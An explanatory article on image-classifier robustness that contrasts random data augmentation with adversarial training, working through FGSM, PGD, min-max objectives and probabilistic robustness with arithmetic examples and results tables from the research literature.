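# Adversarial training and data augmentation: how they differ, and what adversarial examples reveal about a model

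## What are data augmentation, adversarial examples and adversarial training?

Data augmentation and adversarial training are two ways of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training inputs. Data augmentation makes random changes, such as crops and flips, that the model will probably encounter in use. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change that makes the current model give a wrong answer, and the model is then trained to give the right answer for that altered input. Researchers worked out the difference on image classifiers, mostly between 2013 and 2017, and it is still easiest to learn with images.

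### Classifiers, losses and test sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels and ten labels, 0 to 9. The classifier's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written together as θ.

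Training adjusts the parameters θ in many small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it gives y a low one. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The direction of each step comes from a gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises.

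One can also hold the parameters θ fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one slope per input value. For an image, this gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but anyone who has the parameters can compute it quickly with backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes the training gradient. The attacks described below start from the input gradient.

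Developers split their labelled data so that they can check whether a model has done more than memorise its training examples. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. The test set should be used only for the final score. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), the most widely used version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet test labels are not public, so papers report the validation score instead, which they count as a weakness. All parts of a split normally come from one source, so a good test score is evidence about further images from that source. Mucsányi and colleagues write that models generalise well within the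 distribution of their training data and usually work much worse once the conditions of use change.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds variety to a training set without anyone having to label more images. Each time an image comes up in training, the program randomly alters it, for example by cropping an edge, mirroring it left to right or rotating it a few degrees, and keeps the label. One photograph of a cat becomes hundreds of slightly different ones, which gives the model many chances to learn that the cat's position doesn't affect the label.

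Data augmentation assumes that the label is still correct after the change. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored handwritten digit is often not a digit at all, and a 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9, so someone who knows the task has to choose the transformations. The method also assumes that the altered images resemble those the model will meet in use, as off-centre and slightly tilted cats do. In practice, this second assumption is not always followed. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists popular techniques such as Cutout, which blanks out a random region of the image, and MixUp, which overlays two images and blends their labels. A camera would not be expected to produce such images. But as with crops and flips, the program picks these alterations at random without using the model, which is the property that matters most here.

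### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people can hardly see. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, traces earlier attacks of this kind, on simple spam filters, back to 2004.

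An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. If an attacker repaints a 3 as an 8 and the model answers "8", the input is not an adversarial example, because 8 is now the correct answer.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write S for the perturbation set, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to x. The most common choice of S lets each pixel change by at most a fixed amount ε. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit, because the ℓ∞ size of a change is the size of its largest entry. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, all the pixels may change by ε at once.

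A sensible ε depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. They justified this large value by noting that the digits are close to pure black and white and that people can read the altered ones without difficulty. Photographs need a far smaller ε. In the paper's best-known example, the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 per pixel value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, it labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

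Limits on pixel changes are convenient, but they exclude some changes that look harmless to a person. *ADef* (2018) describes an attack that slightly bends the image instead of adding something to it, and reports that this fools undefended MNIST and ImageNet classifiers in around 99% of cases. Shifting a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the brightness there by far more than ε, so a bent image may lie outside the usual perturbation set and still look untouched.

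### The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters, which the attacker does not change. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Multiplying the result by ε and adding it to x gives the altered image x′. The attack brightens each pixel by ε where that raises the loss, and darkens it by ε where darkening raises the loss.

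In an image of only three pixels, with slopes of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 and an ε of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. If the slopes hold along the whole step, the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.092. The third pixel has little effect on the loss but still changes by the full 0.1, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and a smaller change would raise the loss less. In a real image, thousands of such small contributions add up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that a final step clips any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image.

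For logistic regression, a simple linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. In a deep network, the slopes shift along the way, so the formula is only an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for producing the best possible attack. So when FGSM fails to fool a model, a better search may still succeed within the same limit.

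Projected gradient descent (PGD) is such a search. It takes many small FGSM-style steps, recomputing the gradient before each one, and moves the image back into the perturbation set whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues restart PGD from many random points in the set so that the result does not depend on one unlucky start.

### Adversarial training and the distinction of 2014

Adversarial training feeds adversarial examples back to the model with their correct labels. The program alters a batch of training images to attack the current model, updates the parameters on the altered images, and then attacks the updated model with the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. The examples must be regenerated throughout training because a fixed collection (a static adversarial set) reflects the weaknesses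 of the model it was made to attack, while the model in training keeps changing. Mądry and colleagues later formalised the aim as minimising the worst loss that any change in S can cause.

Data augmentation and adversarial training both train a model on altered images, but Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish them by the kind of alteration. Data augmentation usually applies transformations that are expected to occur in the test set, such as translations (small shifts of the image). A shifted cat is included because the model is likely to encounter shifted cats. Adversarial training uses inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally but that expose flaws" in the model's decision function, the rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The altered panda is included because the model misclassifies it as a gibbon.

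Many people classify adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation. Zhao and colleagues group random crops, Cutout and adversarial examples under "data enhancement", and NIST describes adversarial training as a method that augments the training data. This grouping is reasonable, but it obscures how the changes to the data are chosen, so it is more useful to reserve "data augmentation" for changes that take no account of the model.

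The same operation can produce either augmented data or an adversarial example. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without using gradients. Cropping is also one of the most common augmentations, but in augmentation a program picks the crop at random, whereas an attacker picks one because it gets past the detector. The case also suggests that inputs "unlikely to occur naturally" can become common once someone profits from producing them.

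### Testing, and what "held-out" means

Testing a model on adversarial examples is consistent with the 2014 statement. They are rare among naturally occurring images, so an ordinary test set contains few or none. Researchers therefore make them deliberately and report the result separately. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack has altered them. This figure means little unless researchers also report the attack and the value of ε.

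The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues reports error rates on both clean and adversarial images. Their adversarially trained network had an average error of 0.782% on clean MNIST test images over five training runs. On FGSM versions of the images, its error was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. No one could have predicted these adversarial error rates from the clean one. The team also used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the clean validation error had levelled off and gave little guidance.

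Those test images were "held out", meaning the network had not trained on them. The term is ambiguous in this field because testers can hold out different things.

"Held-out" usually describes inputs. Szegedy and colleagues use it for images that the network did not see in training but that come from the same distribution. The 17.9% figure is a held-out result only in this sense, because the images were new but the attack, FGSM, had also generated the training examples.

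A tester can instead hold out the attack method, for instance by training a model on FGSM examples and testing it with PGD under the same ε. The perturbation set is the same, but PGD searches it more thoroughly. The model may have learned to resist the points that FGSM finds while adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the set.

The tester can also hold out the type of perturbation. *ADef* includes such a test, which uses bent digits to attack adversarially trained MNIST networks. Even a perfect defence against the original perturbation set, S, would not guarantee resistance to this attack, because the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues aim for covers only the changes in S, and a bent digit can lie outside it. A report that a defence "works on held-out attacks" could refer to new images, a new search method or a new kind of change, and success on one does not carry over to the others.

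## How does training on the worst input differ from training on random variations?

Suppose a developer chooses a perturbation set S, such as every change of at most ε per pixel, and wants a model that still works after any of those changes. The developer can train on changes drawn at random from S, or search S for the change that raises the model's loss the most and train on that. The images, labels and permitted changes are the same either way, but the resulting models can behave very differently under attack.

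### Average loss and maximum loss

Training on random changes looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ average over random δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training on the worst change looks for the parameters that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change added to the image. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the objectives in this form and traces training with random changes back to 1992.

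For any given model, the average loss over random changes within S can't exceed the loss from the worst change in S. If the worst change gives a loss of 0.2, the average is 0.2 or less, however the random changes are distributed within S. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss over noisy images.

A model's average loss over random changes to an input can be low even when its loss on the worst change is high. Suppose an image has 1,000 possible changes, of which 999 give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 4.6. The model gives the correct label a probability of about 90% in the 999 cases and 1% in the other, yet the average loss is only 0.1045. Random augmentation would draw the harmful change about once in every 1,000 uses of the image, so that change would have little effect on training.

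The bound compares two losses of the same model, so it doesn't imply that a model trained on maximum losses will have a lower average loss than one trained on average losses. There is no reason to expect this, since the second model was optimised for average loss.

The bound also requires the true maximum loss, but a training program uses only the loss at the change its attack finds. If the attack returns one of the 999 harmless changes, the program records a loss of 0.1. This is below the average of 0.1045, so the loss that training minimizes is no longer an upper bound on the average. An experiment described below shows that attacks on rotated images do fail this badly in practice.

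### Random noise in many dimensions

A linear classifier shows how far apart the average and the maximum can be. Suppose it multiplies each of the 784 pixel values of a digit by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total, called the score. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The digit has a score of 1, and a positive score is correct. Each pixel may change by ε = 0.25. (The arithmetic ignores the clipping of pixel values to their valid range.)

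We first add noise by tossing a coin at each pixel to decide whether to add or subtract 0.25. Each toss raises or lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and most of these changes cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of n independent steps grows with √n, so 784 steps of 0.0025 give a standard deviation of 28 × 0.0025 = 0.07. A typical noisy copy of the digit has a score between 0.93 and 1.07. The answer is wrong if the score becomes negative, which would require more than 592 of the 784 tosses to lower it. On average 392 do, with a standard deviation of 14. The chance of a wrong answer is below one in 10⁴⁴ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind.

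An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by exactly as much as the noise did, but lower every pixel that has a positive weight and raise every pixel that has a negative one. All 784 changes then reduce the score. It falls by 784 × 0.0025 = 1.96, from 1 to −0.96, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The worst change also affects training far more than random noise does. If the classifier is a logistic regression, it gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the loss on the clean digit is 0.3133. The average loss over noisy copies is 0.3137, so training on them is almost the same as training on the clean digit. The worst change raises the loss to 1.28. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in general, noise with a mean of zero has an expected effect of zero on the score, and that in many cases it makes the image easier to classify. They describe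 adversarial training as a search for hard examples among the noisy ones.

For any list of weights w, coin-toss noise of size ε moves the score with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ (the L2 norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The worst change moves it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of their absolute values. If all n weights have the same size, the second number is √n times the first, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 518 times for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. If only one weight is nonzero, the two numbers are equal, and a random change is the worst change half the time. Noise is therefore much weaker than the worst change when many inputs each matter a little.

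In the linear case, one can also write down what adversarial training does. It replaces the score s in the loss by s − ε‖w‖₁, which gives

ln(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖₁)))

The model can lower this loss by increasing its score on correct answers or by reducing ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights directly to the loss. That penalty remains however confident the model becomes, while the adversarial one fades once the score is far above ε‖w‖₁. Consistent with this, they found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on MNIST, but weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients neither hurt nor helped.

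Because noise and attacks affect classifiers so differently, researchers measure robustness to each separately. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer, and uses a different definition for robustness to random uniform noise.

### Noise against FGSM on MNIST

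Deep networks aren't linear, so the calculation is only a guide to their behavior. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST with maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. They also trained control networks on images with two kinds of random noise and attacked them with FGSM, as they did the ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

| Training | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence in wrong answers |
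|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Noise of +ε or −ε at each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The coin-toss noise is a particularly good control because it changes every pixel by the full ε, as FGSM normally does, and differs only in how it picks the signs. Random signs lowered the error by about three points, while signs taken from the gradient lowered it by more than seventy. The paper gives one figure for each kind of noise, so the small differences among the first three rows may be due to chance.

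Adversarial training also reduced the error on clean test images, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a network with 240 units per layer. A larger network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted slightly under ordinary training and had a clean error of 1.14%, compared with 0.782% after adversarial training. In these experiments, adversarial training brought the benefit that developers usually seek from augmentation, even though no one expected its training inputs to appear in the test set.

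The team also tested each network on images made to attack the other. FGSM images made for the adversarially trained network caused an error of 40.9% on the ordinary one. Images made for the ordinary network caused an error of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from images made for that network itself. So for some digits, FGSM failed to find a harmful change using the network's own gradient, even though the other network's gradient led to one within the same limit. The 17.9% therefore underestimates the worst-case error, and the loss minimised during training was also below the true maximum.

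Later experiments with photographs and a stronger attack also found that training on noise gave little protection. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods, tested models against 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. A network trained on images with uniform noise classified 0.05% of the attacked images correctly, while one trained on PGD examples classified 49.46% correctly.

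### Random and worst-case rotations

Rotations and translations allow a different comparison, because both training methods can use images that a camera might well produce. The worst case is also much easier to find, because three numbers (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift) fully describe each change, and a tester can try nearly every combination.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Their strongest attack was a grid search over 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations. The model counts as correct on an image only if it classifies all 775 versions correctly.

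The experiments compared several training methods. Standard training on these two datasets already includes random crops. Random augmentation adds one random rotation and shift from the permitted range each time an image is used. Worst-of-10 training applies ten random transformations from the same range to each image, runs the current model on all ten versions, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training because the model has to process all ten versions before learning from one.

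| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

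On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised grid accuracy by 56 points, and worst-of-10 training added another 10. A test with random transformations would hardly have revealed the second gain, because the two models score less than two points apart on that test. Engstrom and colleagues write in their introduction that extra augmentation only marginally increases robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their figures support this only for ImageNet. On MNIST, augmentation alone raised grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79%, which left little room for worst-of-10 training to improve on it (it reached 97.32%).

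The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the augmented model also lost ten points on unaltered photographs. The grid includes the unaltered image, so one can calculate the share of each model's correct answers that survive the search: 41% for the standard model, 50% for the augmented model and 69% for the worst-of-10 model. Augmentation made correct answers more stable but reduced their number, and worst-of-10 training improved stability clearly more.

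Engstrom and colleagues also tried a gradient attack, which took 200 PGD steps over the angle and the two shifts. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 62.69% under this attack, 60.93% under one random transformation, 20.13% under the worst of ten and 2.80% under the grid search. The gradient attack therefore did slightly less damage than a single random transformation did on average. If the team had trained against it, the loss they minimised might not have been an upper bound on the average loss over random transformations. When they plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks, and an attack that only moves uphill stops at the first one it reaches.

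For pixel changes, the gradient is far better than random sampling at finding harmful perturbations. In the linear example above, the most harmful of ten noisy copies lowers the score by about 0.11 on average, the most harmful of a million lowers it by about 0.34, and one gradient step lowers it by 1.96. Ten random draws cover a useful part of a three-dimensional perturbation set but almost none of a 784-dimensional one. Training on the worst case therefore requires a search method that suits the perturbation set.

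The choice of perturbations matters just as much. In the same paper, models adversarially trained on pixel changes did poorly on rotations and shifts. Their grid accuracy was 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and 1.20% on MNIST, compared with 26.02% on MNIST for a model without that training.

Random draws can also do better than they did in this comparison. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same range of rotations and shifts but added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's output for a transformed image differed from its output for the original. They report that training with this penalty on random transformations roughly matched the worst-case accuracy of adversarial training with a fraction of the computation, though they consider the random version suboptimal.

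Their theory explains why this can work. If a model gives the same output for every permitted version of an image, its loss is also the same for every version, so the average loss equals the maximum. Yang and colleagues prove that all models with the lowest possible worst-case loss are invariant in this way, provided that the available models include invariant ones and that each image belongs to exactly one family of interchangeable versions. The second condition is a reasonable idealisation for rotations but fails for pixel changes, because an image can lie within ε of many others that are not within ε of each other.

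### Three differences that usually occur together

The altered panda in the 2014 paper differs from a randomly shifted cat because an algorithm computed the change using the model under attack, training on such images aims to reduce the maximum loss, and a camera would be unlikely to produce the image. Other training methods have only some of these properties, so each is worth checking separately.

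| Training inputs | Does the choice depend on the current model? | Which loss does training minimise? | Are such inputs expected in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and small shifts | No | Average | Yes |
| Random pixel noise | No | Average | Only if faint |
| Worst-of-10 rotations | Yes | Approximate maximum | Yes |
| Adversarial examples generated once | No | Average over a fixed collection | Only from an attacker |
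| Adversarial examples regenerated in training | Yes | Approximate maximum | Only from an attacker |

Pixel noise is generated like other data augmentation, by a program that runs without using the model. Whether the noisy images are realistic depends on the strength of the noise. Cameras routinely produce faint noise, but no ordinary scanner shifts every pixel of a digit by a quarter of the brightness range, as the noise in the MNIST experiment could. Strong noise therefore falls outside the 2014 description of augmentation, and it also provides almost none of the protection that adversarial training does.

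Worst-of-10 training takes ten slightly rotated or shifted copies of each photograph and trains on the one the current model does worst on. This selection makes it a form of adversarial training, even though random augmentation could have produced the same images. On CIFAR-10, the selection raised grid accuracy by 10 points over random augmentation. Both methods drew from the same range of transformations, so realism can't explain the gain.

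Training on adversarial examples generated only once resembles adversarial training but works more like augmentation, because the examples were made for an earlier or different model. For example, the linear classifier's worst perturbation is a fixed pattern of +0.25 and −0.25 that follows the signs of its weights. Suppose training on that pattern reverses the sign of half the weights. The old pattern's effects on the score now cancel, so the new model has a low loss on the static adversarial set. Yet every weight still has size 0.01, so a new pattern can again move the score by 1.96. Examples made for a different model were also weaker on MNIST, where images made for another network fooled the ordinary network 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for images made for the ordinary network.

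Dependence on the current model is the easiest of the three properties to check, because anyone can see it in the training code. Judging whether an input is expected in use requires predicting what inputs the model will receive. Reading the code is also not enough to tell whether an input is the worst one, because a program that searches for the maximum loss may fall well short of it, as the gradient attack on rotations did.

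### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Training on the worst input minimises the maximum loss, so one harmful change in a million can determine the result, whereas training on random variations minimises the average loss, which that change barely affects. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes the difference using the probability that a model's answer stays the same when noise is added. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether this probability is below one, while average-case robustness is the probability itself. Several groups have looked for a training objective between the maximum and the average.

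Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale. Their objective, as Robey and colleagues present it, raises each loss to a power q, averages the results over random changes and takes the q-th root:

( average over random δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

When q = 1, this is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. For the image with 999 losses of 0.1 and one of 4.6, it is 0.10 for q = 1, 0.18 for q = 2, 2.3 for q = 10 and 4.3 for q = 100. Robey and colleagues object that this quantity is hard to compute during training. They also point out that q has no clear meaning for a user, because a value of 10 does not indicate what share of changes the model will withstand.

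Their own method, probabilistically robust learning, starts from that share. The developer chooses a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. For each image, the objective is the smallest number u that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of random changes. In the example, a tolerance of 1% excludes the one harmful change in 1,000, so u is 0.1, but at 0.05% that change counts, and u is 4.6.

This threshold is difficult to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues minimise a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst share ρ of the losses. With a tolerance of 1%, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10 of the 1,000 changes, which is 0.55. CVaR is never lower than the threshold u, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on u. For each image, the program draws random changes, estimates where the worst share begins and trains on the changes whose losses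 exceed that point.

In the linear example, random noise lowers the score by more than 0.16 in only 1% of draws, so a score of 0.17 is enough to meet a tolerance of 1%. Withstanding every permitted change takes a score above 1.96. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy that a model must give up for probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not for a tolerance of exactly zero. A model can therefore reach the intermediate goal with little loss of accuracy, but as the linear example shows, it can still be very vulnerable to an attacker.

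Their CIFAR-10 results, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel value, fit this expectation. The last column gives the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random noise | PGD attack | Correct under at least 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
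| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| PGD examples | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Probabilistically robust learning had the best score in the last column, which is what it was designed to achieve, and lost less than one point on unaltered images. Under the PGD attack, it did no better than ordinary training, so on this dataset it is best understood as a much improved form of noise training. On MNIST, it reached 26.03% under attack, compared with 94.45% for PGD training. Robey and colleagues also show that lowering ρ increases adversarial accuracy but reduces clean accuracy, so where the method falls between the extremes depends on how ρ is set.

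The ranking in the last column depends on which images are counted. An image that a model misclassifies without noise will nearly always fail the 99% test too, so counting every image penalises the PGD-trained model for its lower clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy gives about 98% for PGD training, 94% for probabilistically robust learning and 84% for ordinary training. *PRBench* counts only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, and finds the same order in its own experiments, with 98.01% for PGD training, 92.56% for CVaR training and 89.82% for ordinary training. It treats the inclusion of misclassified images in the 2022 code as a probable inconsistency. Both ways of counting seem legitimate, since a company that deploys a classifier will care about the share of all images it classifies correctly, while a researcher who studies stability may prefer to exclude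 images that the model misclassifies without noise.

The choice also affects the broader conclusion of *PRBench* that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free" and that separate methods for this purpose may have limited practical use. Multiplying its noise scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly. Under uniform noise of strength 0.03, this is about 93% for the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model and about 84% for the PGD-trained one. At strength 0.12, it is about 66% for the noise-trained model and 80% for the PGD-trained one. So the claim holds for strong noise, but under faint noise the PGD-trained model's lower clean accuracy outweighs its greater stability.

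More recent methods start from adversarial examples and change how the program selects or weights them. *PRBench* includes one from 2025 called AT-PR, which runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 86.35% and a robust accuracy of 46.53% under PGD, compared with 83.83% and 49.46% for ordinary PGD training. AT-PR is a compromise between training on random noise and training on the worst input, but it is slower than both. One pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for noise.

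*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) adds random noise to each step of the attack, so that the attack samples many harmful changes instead of moving towards a single one. It then weights each example by e^(−β × loss), which reduces the influence of the most extreme cases. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the resulting model resisted 80.62% of random perturbations at the strongest level tested, compared with 77.03% for a model trained with PGD. It was less accurate than the PGD-trained model under a PGD attack (32.53% versus 45.80%), and clean accuracy was almost the same.

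Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weighting with much of the improvement, but the evidence for this is mixed. With their example value of β = 0.001, losses of 0.1 and 4.6 receive weights that differ by less than half a percent. When they removed the weights from the ResNet-18 model, resistance to random perturbations fell only from 80.62% to 79.81%, so most of the gain over PGD training came from the noisy attack. With a larger network, removing the weights lowered resistance by about three points and eliminated the gain. On ResNet-18, the whole method lowers accuracy under attack by 13 points and raises accuracy under strong random noise by less than 4, which makes sense only where no one is searching for the worst input.

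## How does adversarial training minimise error under malicious perturbation?

In the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training images and kept replacing random parts of the pool with new ones. The error on clean test images fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

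They saw the pool as an adaptive version of the random deformations that image classifiers already trained on. They argued that these deformations are inefficient because they resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training.

The gain appeared only when the program attacked the hidden layers too, with a separate pool for each layer's outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that this works badly in networks whose units can output arbitrarily large values. The hidden values grow so large that a fixed perturbation no longer matters, so perturbing the input is usually better. The 2013 figures also measure only error on unperturbed inputs, so they don't show how well the network resisted new attacks.

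### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues turned the procedure into an explicit min-max problem, in which the parameters θ are chosen to minimise the average of the maximum loss that any change in the perturbation set S can cause. The attacker finds the permitted change that most increases the loss of a fixed network, and the developer chooses parameters that keep this maximum loss low. Mathematicians have long studied problems of this form in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions with the best worst case. Mądry and colleagues trace these problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about minimising the maximum risk in 1945.

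Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their method as minimising a worst-case error, and two other groups wrote down versions of the min-max problem in 2015. But these groups worked with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues first fixed the perturbation set S, then asked how close any attack comes to the true maximum within it. In this framing, FGSM and PGD are both methods of approximating that maximum, and FGSM is the rougher of the two.

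A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within S, so it wasn't obvious that anyone could solve this problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks far apart from one another, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectures that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than PGD, though it acknowledges that a rare, much higher peak could still exist. This evidence concerns pixel changes. For rotations, a gradient attack did get stuck on low peaks.

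### The training algorithm

Each round of PGD training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add to each image a random change from S.
3. Attack the current network by repeating this step k times: x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) ).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ on the attacked images, with their original labels, and use it to update θ.
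5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

In step 3, α is the size of each small move, and Π is the projection. Under the usual pixel limit, the projection resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer, as Cevher (2023) points out in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Training updates the images and the parameters in turn, holding one fixed while it changes the other.

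Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Both sets of steps add up to more than ε, so a pixel that starts near its original value can reach either limit. One random start per image was enough, because the image gets a new start each time it comes up. They trained only on the attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean images half the weight.

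### One update by hand

Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and no constant term. The input is (0.5, 0.2), its label is +1, and an attacker can change each input value by at most ε = 0.3. The score on the unchanged input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is positive, so the model predicts the correct label.

The attacker lowers the first value because its weight is positive and raises the second because its weight is negative. This gives the adversarial input (0.2, 0.5), with a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model now classifies it incorrectly.

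For logistic regression, a training step of size 1 on an input with label +1 adds p times that input to the weights, where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. On the adversarial input, p is 0.525, so the weights change by 0.525 × (0.2, 0.5). On the clean input, p is 0.310, so they change by 0.310 × (0.5, 0.2).

| | Weights | Clean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
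| Before the step | (2, −1) | 0.800 | −0.100 |
| After a step on the clean input | (2.155, −0.938) | 0.890 | −0.038 |
| After a step on the adversarial input | (2.105, −0.738) | 0.905 | +0.052 |

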